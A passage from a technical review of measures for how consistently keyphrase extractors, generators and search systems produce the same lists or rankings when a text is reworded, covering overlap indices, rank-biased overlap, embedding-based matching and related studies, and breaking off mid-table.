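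Kuncheva's index requires lists of equal length, so it cannot be used with most generative systems. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 stability measures against five requirements. A measure should work for lists of any length, rise as the selections become less variable, stay within fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the lists are identical, and have a constant average for random selections. None of the measures met all five requirements, though Jaccard and Dice failed only the last one.

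Their own measure meets all five. It represents each list as a row of zeros and ones, with one column for every item in the pool, and calculates how much each column varies from row to row. If d is the size of the pool and k̄ is the average list length, then:

S = 1 − (average variance of the columns) / [(k̄/d) × (1 − k̄/d)].

The denominator is the variance expected if the selections were random. With two lists, a column has a variance of 0.5 if its item is in only one of them, and 0 otherwise. When the list of four is contained in the list of eight and the pool has 100 items, four items are in only one list, so the average variance is 4 × 0.5/100 = 0.02. The average list length is 6, so the denominator is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564, and S = 1 − 0.02/0.0564 = 0.65.

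For lists of equal length, S equals Kuncheva's index. As the pool grows, the correction for chance shrinks and S approaches the Dice coefficient, which is 0.67 here. A corrected score is therefore easier to compare with a Dice score than with a Hooper score. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Those labels do not apply to Hooper's measure. Two lists of five with four items in common score 0.79 after correction with a pool of 100, but only 0.67 on Hooper's measure.

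Applying the correction to keyphrases requires deciding which phrases a random choice could include. For an extractor, these are the candidate phrases in the text. If an abstract has 30 candidates and all of them remain after the rewrite, two random choices of five would average about 0.10 on Hooper's measure. A generator has so many possible phrases that random choices would almost never match. Some of an extractor's uncorrected score may therefore come from having fewer phrases to choose from.

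Real systems do not choose every phrase with equal probability, and some phrases suit many documents. In the pairs of separate papers that Houbre and colleagues assembled, the shared keyphrases were often broad ones such as "design" or "algorithms". On average, authors had assigned each shared keyphrase to 24 papers, compared with 2 for keyphrases in the whole test collection. A system that favours such phrases will give the same phrases for two versions more often than the formulas for random choice predict.

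A more realistic baseline compares the system's list for each original with its list for the rewrite of an unrelated document. A system that returns the same list for every input would score 1 on these mismatched pairs too.

### Choosing a measure

The last column gives each score for a list of four phrases that all appear in a list of eight.

| What the researcher wants to know | Measure | Score |
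|---|---|---|
| What share of all the distinct phrases is in both lists? | Hooper's | 0.50 |
| What share of all the distinct words is in both lists? | Rodgers' | Depends on the words |
| How many phrases recur, relative to the average list length? | Dice | 0.67 |
| Does the shorter list contain anything new? | Overlap coefficient | 1.00 |
| How much of the original's list survives the rewrite? | c divided by the length of the original's list | 0.50 if that list has eight phrases, 1.00 if it has four |
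| How far does agreement exceed chance? | Nogueira and colleagues' measure | 0.65 with a pool of 100 |

Hooper's measure is a reasonable default for keyphrases because most earlier indexing studies used it, but it should be reported with the list lengths. Corrected scores are most useful when systems choose from pools of very different sizes. All of these measures ignore order. If an index keeps only the first three phrases, a rewrite that moves a phrase from first to fifth removes it from the index, but the two full lists would still score 1 on every measure in the table.

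## Measuring whether two versions give the same ranking

Order matters for search results as well as for keyphrases, because searchers pay most attention to the first few results. Even a small rewrite can move an item far down a ranking.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) gives an example with LIME, a tool that ranks the words of a text by how much they influenced a classifier's decision. The classifier diagnosed peptic ulcers from a description of a patient's symptoms. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" left the diagnosis the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in the ranking.

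The order of a list can also vary separately from its contents. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times each from two countries. Two answers to the same question had different first items 32 percent of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both first items appeared in both lists. The questions were repeated word for word, so these figures measure repeatability rather than consistency under rewrites.

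Zunde and Dexter (1969) addressed a similar concern in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposing a measure that gives two indexers more credit for agreeing on important terms than on minor ones. They based it on fuzzy sets, in which an item can belong to a set to some degree. With rank measures, an item's importance depends instead on its position in the list.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient

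Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient, the two best-known measures for comparing rankings, work poorly on keyphrase lists. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's coefficient uses the number of places each item moved. For n items, it is 1 − 6 × (the sum of the squared moves) / (n × (n² − 1)). Both range from −1 for reversed lists to 1 for identical ones.

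One problem with Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient is that they count a swap at the top of the list the same as a swap at the bottom. If a rewrite turns the list (a, b, c, d, e) into (b, a, c, d, e), tau is 0.8 and Spearman's coefficient is 0.9. Swapping d and e instead gives the same scores. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) mentions several versions of tau that give the top more weight, but these still require both lists to contain the same items.

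That requirement is the more serious problem, because rewrites often replace phrases. Take one original list and two possible lists for its rewrite:

- S = (a, b, c, d, e)
- L1 = (a, b, c, d, f), which replaces the last phrase
- L2 = (f, b, c, d, e), which replaces the first

Tau needs a position for every phrase in both lists, so a phrase missing from one list must be either left out or assigned a position. Leaving out e and f when comparing S with L1, or a and f when comparing S with L2, gives a perfect score of 1 both times, even though a phrase was replaced. Placing each missing phrase at the end of the list that lacks it gives a tau of 0.87 for L1 but −0.20 for L2. The negative score means that S and L2 are closer to reversed than to identical, although four phrases have the same positions in both. This method also assumes that the missing phrase would have ranked sixth, when it could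 have ranked much lower.

### Rank-biased overlap

*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduces rank-biased overlap (RBO), designed to compare lists that are incomplete or share only some items.

1. Overlap. For each depth d, count the items that are in the top d of both lists. Call this number X_d.
2. Agreement. Divide the overlap by the depth, so A_d = X_d / d.
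3. Weighted sum. Choose a number p between 0 and 1, called the persistence, and compute RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …). Each depth has p times the weight of the one above it. The factor (1 − p) makes the weights add up to 1, so identical lists score 1.
4. Extrapolation. The sum has no end, but real lists do. For two lists of length k, assume that agreement stays at A_k at every greater depth. Those depths then add p^k × A_k to the score.

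The table shows the calculation for the lists above.

| Depth | Agreement, S and L1 | Agreement, S and L2 | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Below 5 (assumed) | 4/5 | 4/5 | 0.590 | 0.031 |

The weighted sum of the agreements is 0.87 for L1 and 0.68 for L2 at p = 0.9, and 0.99 and 0.31 at p = 0.5. Hooper's measure (the Jaccard index) is 0.67 for both pairs. RBO scores the pairs differently because a different first phrase lowers agreement from depth 1 onwards, while a different fifth phrase has no effect until depth 5.

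An RBO score can be lower than the Jaccard score even when the shared items keep their places, because the replaced items may have been near the top. For example, S and L2 score 0.67 on Jaccard and 0.31 on RBO at p = 0.5, although their four shared phrases are in exactly the same places. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compares the sources that AI search engines cite from one day to the next. It reports an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.35 and RBO between 0.21 and 0.26, and takes this as a sign that the rank order changes too, but the lower RBO alone does not prove that.

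### Choosing p

The persistence p is the probability that an imagined reader, who always looks at the first item, goes on from each item to the next. This reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average. The third and fourth columns below show how much of the score depends on the top items in long rankings.

| p | Average items read | RBO if only the first item matches | RBO if only the first five match | S and L1 | S and L2 |
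|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

At p = 0.99, both pairs score close to 0.80, the share of phrases that the two lists in each pair have in common, so order hardly affects the score for lists of five.

The choice of p can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose that after a rewrite, system X replaces the first of its five phrases and keeps the other four, while system Y keeps its first two and replaces the other three. At p = 0.9, X scores 0.68 and Y scores 0.54. At p = 0.5, X scores 0.31 and Y scores 0.89. Researchers should therefore choose p before they see the results, based on how people will use the list.

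Burger and colleagues chose p based on how many items matter. For one dataset, they wanted the top five words to have 90 percent of the weight, and for two others they wanted the top three or top two to have 95 percent. For a list of five keyphrases, 90 percent corresponds to a p of about 0.76.

The common choice of p = 0.9 suits longer lists. With only five phrases, 59 percent of the weight falls on depths past the end of the list. Webber and colleagues also give lower and upper bounds, which assume that the unseen items match as little or as much as possible. At p = 0.9, the score for S and L1 could be from 0.61 to 0.99, and the score for S and L2 from 0.42 to 0.80. At p = 0.5, each range is about 0.01 wide.

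### Short lists and ties

Extrapolation makes sense for an extractive system that scored thirty candidates and returned the top five, because the rest of the ranking exists, but it makes less sense for a generative system that produced nothing beyond its list. In the earlier example, a list of eight phrases and a list of four of them score 0.50 on Hooper's measure. If the four are the first four in the same order, their extrapolated RBO score is 1 for any p, because the lists agree perfectly to the end of the shorter one and extrapolation extends that agreement. When list lengths vary, an extrapolated RBO score therefore needs to be reported with a set measure such as Hooper's.

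Ties can also change the consistency score. TF-IDF, for example, can give two phrases the same weight. If software breaks ties alphabetically, both lists put the tied phrases in the same order and the system looks more consistent than it is. If it breaks them at random, the consistency score varies from run to run. Corsi and Urbano found ties in 72 percent of the rankings that research groups submitted to a web search evaluation between 2009 and 2014. In about a tenth of their comparisons, the two ways of breaking ties gave RBO scores that differed by more than the usual rounding to two decimals.

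The table shows three ways to include ties in the calculation, applied at p = 0.5 to lists containing only the phrases a and b.

| Treatment of ties | Both lists tie a and b | Only one list ties them |
|---|---|---|
| Tied items all take the top rank of their group | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Average agreement over every possible order | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same average, corrected for the information lost to ties | 1.00 | 0.85 |

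Averaging over orders suits comparisons with a reference ranking, where a tie means the system failed to find the right order. Comparing the rankings for a text and its rewrite involves no reference. A system that ties the same two phrases both times has been consistent, so the corrected version is the better choice because it gives that system a score of 1.

### Five search systems and one hundred topics

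*Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2017) used RBO to measure how much search results depend on the phrasing of a query. Someone might type "how much does a raspberry pi cost" or "price of raspberry pi computer" and want the same pages. The queries came from *UQV100* (2016), a collection by the same four researchers, for which 263 crowd workers read descriptions of 100 information needs and wrote the queries they would use. Correcting spelling and removing duplicates left between 19 and 101 different queries for each need.

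Because there were so many rankings per topic, the researchers compared each one with a central ranking instead of comparing every pair. They built a central ranking for each system on each topic with a method they call rank-biased centroid. They gave the item at rank i in each list a weight of (1 − p) × p^(i−1), added up each item's weights across the lists, and sorted the items by their totals.

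In one example with four lists, item A comes first in two lists, fourth in one and is missing from the last. Item D comes second in three lists and third in the other. At p = 0.6, A's total is 0.89 and D's is 0.86, so A leads. At p = 0.8, D leads by 0.61 to 0.50, because second and third places count for more relative to first place.

A system's consistency on a topic is the average RBO, at p = 0.9, between its ranking for each query and its central ranking. Averaged over the topics, two of the five systems scored about 0.32, two about 0.40 and one 0.44. Scores varied more between topics than between systems. About a quarter of the topics scored below 0.25 and about 12 percent scored above 0.5. The order of the systems also changed from topic to topic, so a system with a higher average was not reliably more consistent on a given topic.

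Topics with higher consistency also tended to have better results. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.70 for quality measures that include results far down the list, and between 0.25 and 0.40 for measures that focus on the top results. The researchers conclude that consistency is a separate property from relevance. They give the example of a search for authoritative newspapers, where one phrasing could return four good newspapers and another could return four different good ones. Someone trying to find the same site again would notice the difference.

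Each central ranking includes the rankings that the researchers then compare with it, which usually makes agreement higher than between two individual rankings. However, the queries may lower agreement because they are different people's attempts to express a need, not checked rewrites of one query. Some are probably vaguer than others, and a search system can reasonably return different pages for those.

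The central ranking is also useful as a search result. For one system, the most popular query for each topic scored 0.41 on NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality. Combining the rankings from all the queries raised the score to 0.55.

### Rankings from neural systems

In a small test, *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found that a neural search model depended more on the wording of the query than a feature-based model did, even though neural models compare learned representations of the query and document. Students and chatbots wrote documents designed to rank highly for three queries on the same topic, and the study compared the three rankings using RBO at p = 0.9. Rankings by BERT, the neural model, were consistently less similar than rankings by LambdaMART, which combined nine features of the query and document. Of the documents that won any query, at least 65 percent won all three with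 LambdaMART, compared with fewer than 9 percent with BERT.

LambdaMART had an advantage unrelated to understanding the queries. Four of its nine features, such as document length, do not depend on the query, which helps keep the ranking stable. The BERT score was one of the other five. Each contest also had only five documents, all written to compete for the same queries, so the gap may differ in an ordinary collection.

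Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran a larger test on video search. CLIP models place text and images in a common space, so a system can rank video frames by their closeness to a written query. They made various changes to 190 queries and ranked about a million frames with seven models. Paraphrases and synonyms left very little overlap between the old and new results, and even adding a full stop changed some rankings. A model that used a large language model to process the query was somewhat more consistent under paraphrasing.

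The paper reports a baseline instability of 0.568 across all types of change combined, defining instability as 1 minus RBO at p = 0.99. The RBO formula printed in the paper cannot have produced that figure. It divides by the depth one time too many, so even identical rankings would score no more than 0.05 and instability could never fall below 0.95. Setting p to 0.99 also fits poorly with the paper's view that the top ten results matter most, since it gives them only about 27 percent of the weight.

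Studies of newer text search models often measure how much quality drops instead of how much the ranking changes. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested how five kinds of query change affect search models built on large language models. Misspellings hurt these models less than older neural ones, but synonyms still caused problems. Paraphrasing did the most harm when queries were short. In *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), the quality score of one model, GTE-Qwen2, rose 5 percent after synonym replacement, but that score doesn't show how much the ranking changed.

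Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, applied extrapolated RBO to film and music recommendations from language models. To test whether stating a user's gender or age changes the list, they first measured how much it changes when the instructions are only paraphrased. On average, the personal details changed the lists more than the paraphrases did.

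### When order expresses importance

A rank measure is appropriate only if the list is ordered by importance. TF-IDF meets this condition because it sorts phrases by a score meant to reflect how well each one characterises the document. If a rewrite moves a phrase from first to fifth, the system's estimate of its importance relative to the others has fallen.

A generative system trained to list phrases in order of appearance does not meet the condition. Suppose it returns "plane sweep algorithm; rectangle intersection problem; design rule checking; multicore systems" for an abstract. If a rewrite moves the sentence about multicore systems to the beginning, the system lists that phrase first and the other three in the same order as before. It has found the same topics and followed its training. Hooper's measure is 1, but because the sentence order changed, extrapolated RBO is 0.83 at p = 0.9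 and only 0.33 at p = 0.5.

The condition also fails for generative systems that output a set, because the order in which software prints the phrases is arbitrary. Sorting the phrases by the probability the model gave each one would produce a ranking, but not necessarily by importance. A phrase's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so long phrases tend to rank lower than short ones.

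Even real rankings may not be comparable if position means different things in different systems. For this reason, *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which compares the sources that several AI search engines cite, uses unordered overlap as its main measure and rank-weighted scores only as a check. In a comparison of extractive and generative keyphrase systems, RBO could likewise penalise a generator for following the order of the text, but an extractor only when its scores change.

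## When differently worded outputs count as the same

Measures of overlap and ranking usually rely on exact matching, which counts two items as the same only if their strings are identical, ignoring differences in word endings. Under this rule, "worried" is as different from "alarmed" as it is from "Tuesday". A system can therefore get a low score for two outputs that a reader would consider nearly the same.

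### Partial credit for synonyms

Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives an example with LIME, the tool that ranks words by their influence on a classifier. A patient reports feeling "really sick", having a rash and being "worried". The rewrite changes these words to "real sickly" and "alarmed", and LIME returns two lists of seven words:

- Original: rash, body, worried, really, sick, feeling, over
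- Rewrite: body, rash, alarmed, feeling, sickly, over, real

The lists share four of their ten distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 0.40. The other six words form three pairs: worried and alarmed, really and real, sick and sickly. Burger gives each pair partial credit between 0 and 1, which raises the score to 0.64. If s is the total credit, the weighted index is:

J_w = (c + s) / (a + b − c).

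A score of 0.64 means s = 2.4, or an average of 0.8 per pair. But the denominator counts both words of each pair as distinct, so even perfect synonyms would score only 7/10. Burger's alternative subtracts the number of pairs from the denominator. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva's formula for half matches between indexing terms subtracts the credit from it instead. The table applies all three methods to the LIME lists.

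| Denominator | Paired words unrelated (s = 0) | Average credit of 0.8 (s = 2.4) | Perfect synonyms (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words (10) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Distinct words minus pairs (7) | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Distinct words minus credit (10 − s) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the credit works best. The score stays at 0.40 when the paired words have nothing in common and rises to 1 when they are perfect synonyms.

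Giving credit for synonyms requires a source of word similarity. Burger mainly used GloVe embeddings trained on tweets, but also tried WordNet, a thesaurus-like database in which two words either are synonyms or are not. An algorithm replaced words in short tweets with synonyms to try to push the similarity of the LIME lists below a threshold. Averaged over four thresholds, it succeeded 54 percent of the time with the plain Jaccard index, 34 percent with WordNet credit and 1 percent with GloVe credit. The gap between 34 and 1 percent suggests that the choice of source matters, though Burger concludes that it matters little.

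GloVe may overstate how similar words are. Burger also applied the weighting to rank-biased overlap (RBO) and reports 0.88 for the lists above at p = 0.5. At that setting, half the weight falls on the first item, which is "rash" in one list and "body" in the other. Even with perfect agreement at every other depth, a score of 0.88 requires a credit of at least 0.76 for those two words, which are not synonyms.

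In a companion paper, *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) had the algorithm target the weighted index directly. With a threshold of 60 percent, it succeeded in 5 percent of attempts on one dataset and 14 percent on the other, compared with 100 percent for the plain index. They describe the weighted index as coarse because it falls that far only when the most important words disappear. A high weighted score may therefore mean that LIME is stable or that the measure misses real changes.

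### Pairing the items

Partial credit requires knowing which item to compare with which. In Burger's experiments each change replaces one word with another, so the software has a record that "alarmed" came from "worried". When GPT-4o paraphrases an abstract, there is no such record for the keyphrases, and the researcher has to pair them by similarity. Take these invented similarities between two lists of two phrases:

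| | image recognition | object detection |
|---|---|---|
| **image classification** | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **visual recognition** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Matching each phrase on the left to its closest phrase on the right pairs both with "image recognition", which gives an average of 0.75 but ignores "object detection". Pairing the two closest phrases first and then the leftovers gives (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total gives (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.70. This last method is usually the best choice for measuring consistency because it matches each phrase at most once and doesn't depend on which pair the software picks first.

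### Matching keyphrases by meaning

Wu, Yin and Chang (2023), in *KPEVAL*, found that 75 of 76 recent keyphrase papers used exact matching, 51 of them as the only criterion. Their alternative turns each whole phrase into an embedding and uses the closest match in each direction:

- SemP is the average, over the predicted phrases, of each one's highest similarity to any reference phrase.
- SemR is the average, over the reference phrases, of each one's highest similarity to any predicted phrase.
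- SemF1 = 2 × SemP × SemR / (SemP + SemR).

To measure consistency, a researcher can replace the reference set with the list for the rewrite. If similarity is 1 for identical phrases and 0 for all others, SemP is c/a, SemR is c/b, and SemF1 reduces to 2c/(a + b), the Dice coefficient. A SemF1 score should therefore be compared with a Dice score rather than with Hooper's measure.

One example is a paper on lambda calculus, a formal system for describing computation. Two of the system's four keyphrases match the annotators'. For the other two, the system returns "sums" where the annotators have "strong sums", and "extensional normalisation" where they have "normalisation".

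| Matching rule | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.50 |
| One phrase contains the other | 1.00 |
| Embedding similarity (SemF1) | 0.79 |
| Human ratings of similarity | 0.83 |

SemF1 also agreed most closely with human ratings across 100 documents and five systems, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) more than 0.15 higher than that of any existing measure. However, agreement with human ratings depends on the embedding. For single phrases from computer science papers, exact matching had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings. Using the researchers' own embedding raised the correlation to 0.74, but using SpanBERT lowered it to 0.56.

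Embedding scores also have no natural zero or maximum. With the KPEval embedding, alternative names for the same thing have an average similarity of only 0.58, so a system that switches between two such names loses almost half the credit. Unrelated phrases average 0.02. With another embedding, Phrase-BERT, alternative names average 0.78 and unrelated phrases 0.54, so two lists with nothing in common would score above 0.5, and probably higher still because each phrase is compared with its closest match. The baseline from unrelated documents is therefore especially important.

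In *Meaning in Order, Order in Meaning*, Venturini and Kinkel (2026) combine embeddings with rank to score keyphrases. If annotators assigned R keyphrases, the measure scores only the system's first R. A phrase that exactly matches a reference phrase gets 1, and any other gets its average similarity to the three closest reference phrases. In their example, the references are "neural networks", "machine translation" and "deep learning". "Neural computation" and the much vaguer "AI systems" both get 0.67, because the average over three phrases doesn't show how close the best match was. Venturini and Kinkel have not yet compared the measure with human judgements.

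In another of their cases, which they treat as a near miss that deserves credit, a system returns "fuzzy less strongly semiopen set" where the annotators have "fuzzy strongly semiopen set", and its list scores 0.66. The wording is similar, but in topology the two phrases name different classes of sets.

Embedding similarity can miss such differences, like the one between the patient who has chest pain and the patient who denies it. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) points out that it can also rate related terms such as "cat" and "dog" as highly as synonyms. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) compared short statements about a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. Correct statements were closer to wrong ones with similar wording than to other correct ones.

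### How much inconsistency comes from the matching rule

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompt phrasing that researchers often report in language models comes from how the answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, three multiple-choice and three open-ended, using twelve prompt templates for each. The templates reworded the instructions and changed details such as whether the options had letters or numbers, but left the questions unchanged. The researchers scored the answers with conventional automatic methods where these existed, and also asked another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

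The two scoring methods differed most for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

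In these multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, while the judge evaluates the model's written answer. The drop from 0.28 to 0.005 therefore reflects a change in which output is measured as well as in how answers are matched.

The open-ended benchmarks give a cleaner comparison because both methods score the written answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the conventional score counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". Using the judge instead raised the correlation between rankings from at most 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, the conventional method already treats equivalent expressions as the same, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method. A language model is therefore not essential if a rule can match equivalent answers.

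A model's accuracy can stay stable across templates while it gets different questions right under each one. Hua and colleagues also had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was identical across the templates for only 73 percent of the questions, and for 52 percent on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the human results as support for their conclusion, but the model is sensitive to prompts if its correctness on almost half the GPQA questions depends on the template.

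Agreement across all twelve templates is a strict test, since one different result is enough to fail it. Comparing these figures with a consistency score requires converting them to agreement between pairs of templates. Of the 66 pairs, 55 still agree if one result differs from the other eleven, and 30 agree if the results split evenly. Pairwise agreement is therefore about 85 to 95 percent overall, and 74 to 92 percent on GPQA. Like Srikanth and colleagues' measure, these figures count two different wrong answers as agreement.

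The study shows that poor matching can greatly exaggerate swings in accuracy, but not that it accounts for most prompt sensitivity. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) still find that small formatting changes alter predictions, even from GPT-4o.

### When a rewrite changes the format

A rewrite can also change the form of an answer. *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (Liu and Meng, 2026) tested five small language models on 150 requests and five rewrites of each, with random sampling turned off. When a request called for only a label or a single option, the rewrites often led the models to reply in conversational prose instead. The type of task predicted this better than the choice of model. Exact matching would count such a reply as wrong even if it contained the right answer.

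More lenient matching did not solve the problem, since only about 22 percent of the responses to these rewrites contained the correct label anywhere as a whole word. Some of the others may have expressed it differently, such as by calling a review "favourable" instead of "positive". The result also depends on how clearly each rewrite kept the instruction to give only a label, because prose is a reasonable reply when that instruction is missing.

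Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, kept the format instructions in every rewrite. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to return the results in JSON, a data format that programs can read. With the original prompt and one of its rewrites, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same category for 94 percent of the items, but both outputs contained valid JSON for only 31 percent. Random variation between runs does not explain the missing JSON, because when they ran the original prompt three times, all three outputs contained JSON for 98 percent of the items. Five other models produced JSON in both outputs for at least 84 percent of the items under every rewrite.

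Qwen2.5-7B's categories stay highly consistent after the rewrite, but a program that needs JSON can't use most of the outputs. Reporting format and content separately shows both results.

### The case for exact matching

Exact matching is the right rule when a different string has a different effect, as in a search index. If a rewrite changes a paper's keyphrase from "neural networks" to "deep neural networks", the paper moves to a different index entry, even though the phrases are similar.

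The two phrases also name different concepts, since not every neural network is deep. A rule that counts two phrases as the same when one contains the other would miss this difference, just as it would match "hard problem" with "NP-hard problem", an example from Wu, Yin and Chang. Such a rule can also reward phrases too vague to be useful. In a case from Venturini and Kinkel, a system returned "mobile", "information" and "networks" for a paper whose keyphrases included "mobile ad hoc networks" and "quality information delivery". All three words occur inside those phrases, so the system got a perfect score.

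Exact matching is also easy to reproduce, because it requires no embedding, threshold or model judge. But it can still count different words as the same if word endings are stripped first. The Porter stemmer, which studies such as *ERU-KG* (2025) use for this, reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers".

A similarity threshold has the same weakness as a chain of rewrites. Phrase A may match B, and B may match C, even though A does not match C. The threshold then cannot sort phrases into groups that each name one concept, as an index requires.

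Converting outputs to a standard form before comparing them keeps differences in wording from counting as disagreements. Faghih and colleagues turn each answer into a label, such as a number written in a standard way, and compare the labels exactly. For keyphrases, a thesaurus can replace each variant with a preferred term, so that "NLP" matches "natural language processing" while "neural networks" and "deep neural networks" can remain separate. However, someone has to compile the thesaurus, and any synonym it lacks still counts as a disagreement.

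### Choosing a rule

The right rule for counting two outputs as the same depends on what would go wrong if the output changed. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) similarly distinguishes the many search applications that only need results on the right topic from those that must accept a result only if it expresses the same proposition as the query.

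| Use of the output | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Entries in an index without a thesaurus | Exact matching, ignoring only the differences that the search software ignores |
| Entries in an index with a thesaurus | Exact matching after conversion to preferred terms |
| Numbers or multiple-choice answers | Exact matching after extracting the answer and putting it in a standard form |
| Data for another program | Separate scores for format and content |
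| Finding out whether a system identified the same topics | One-to-one matching by embedding, with a baseline from unrelated documents |
| Free-form answers for people to read | A model judge checked against human judgements |

The last check is necessary because judges vary in how well they agree with people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as judges, and only half agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The same judge can also do worse on some tasks than others. In the study by Hua and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the students was about 0.98 or higher on the multiple-choice benchmarks but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The students also agreed less with each other on NarrativeQA, which suggests that some of its answers were hard to judge.

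The harm done by each kind of error also matters. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which studies simplified legal texts, found that most automatic measures rated meaning preservation higher than people did. For these texts, a measure that is too strict rejects some good simplifications, while one that is too lenient accepts texts that change the law's meaning. A few false matches do less harm in a keyphrase list meant to give readers a rough idea of a paper.

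When the choice is unclear, researchers can check whether many of the outputs that fail exact matching are near misses. *Eye-Q* (2026), a test of visual word puzzles, measured the embedding similarity between each wrong answer and the correct one. Most similarities were low, so the models had usually failed to solve the puzzle rather than just worded the solution differently. To apply the same check to a text and its rewrite, researchers can take only the phrases that exact matching left unpaired and look for equivalents in the other list. The system is mainly changing its wording if most of these phrases have an equivalent, and choosing different topics if few do.

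## Extractive and generative systems compared

Houbre and colleagues expected generative systems to be more consistent than extractive ones, because a generator can name a concept that its input doesn't mention. They based this hypothesis on Inspec, a collection of computer science abstracts to which professional indexers have assigned keyphrases. Shen and colleagues had found in 2022 that 95 percent of Inspec's absent keyphrases, which don't appear in the abstract they are assigned to, occur word for word in another abstract in the collection. Two abstracts can therefore share a concept even if only one contains its name. An extractor can return that name only for the abstract that contains it, while a generator could return it for both. Houbre and colleagues also expected any change that made a generator better at producing absent keyphrases to make it more consistent.

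On rewritten abstracts, neither expectation held up well. TF-IDF, an extractor, was more consistent than seven of the eight generators.

### Ten systems and 280 rewrites

The test began with 500 Inspec abstracts, which have about ten keyphrases each. GPT-4o produced 500 back-translations and 500 paraphrases, and the filters kept 170 of the back-translations and 110 of the paraphrases. In the originals, 79 percent of the indexers' keyphrases were present and 10 percent were reordered, compared with 66 percent and 18 percent in the paraphrases that passed.

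The eight generators come from six designs, two of which Houbre and colleagues trained in two ways:

- CopyRNN (2017) was the first neural keyphrase generator of this type and can copy words from the text. CorrRNN (2018) adds a mechanism that makes the phrases in a list more varied.
- TG-Net (2019) gives extra weight to the title. TGRF (2019) has the same architecture, but its training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out lists and receives a higher reward for better ones.
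- BART (2020) is a general-purpose language model that researchers train further to produce keyphrases.
- One2Set (2021) produces a set of independent phrases instead of one long sequence.
- BART-60p and One2Set-60p have the same designs as BART and One2Set, but their training data included synthetic documents made by combining real ones. In earlier work by the same group, this improved absent keyphrases.

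All eight were trained on KP20k, a collection of about 530,000 records with author-assigned keyphrases. The two extractors, TF-IDF and MultipartiteRank, need no annotated examples. The table gives all scores in percent, sorted by Hooper's measure on the rewrites. The last column shows results from a second test, on pairs of separate papers.

| System | Absent share of its keyphrases | Hooper's, rewrites | Rodgers', rewrites | Hooper's, separate papers |
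|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGRF | 11.7 | 57.6 | 69.0 | 11.7 |
| TF-IDF (extractor) | 0 | 49.3 | 62.2 | 6.3 |
| CorrRNN | 28.8 | 49.0 | 64.9 | 12.0 |
| One2Set-60p | 41.1 | 48.2 | 61.4 | 16.5 |
| MultipartiteRank (extractor) | 0 | 46.4 | 61.2 | 7.2 |
| CopyRNN | 28.2 | 46.2 | 63.4 | 12.5 |
| TG-Net | 28.0 | 45.7 | 62.6 | 13.8 |
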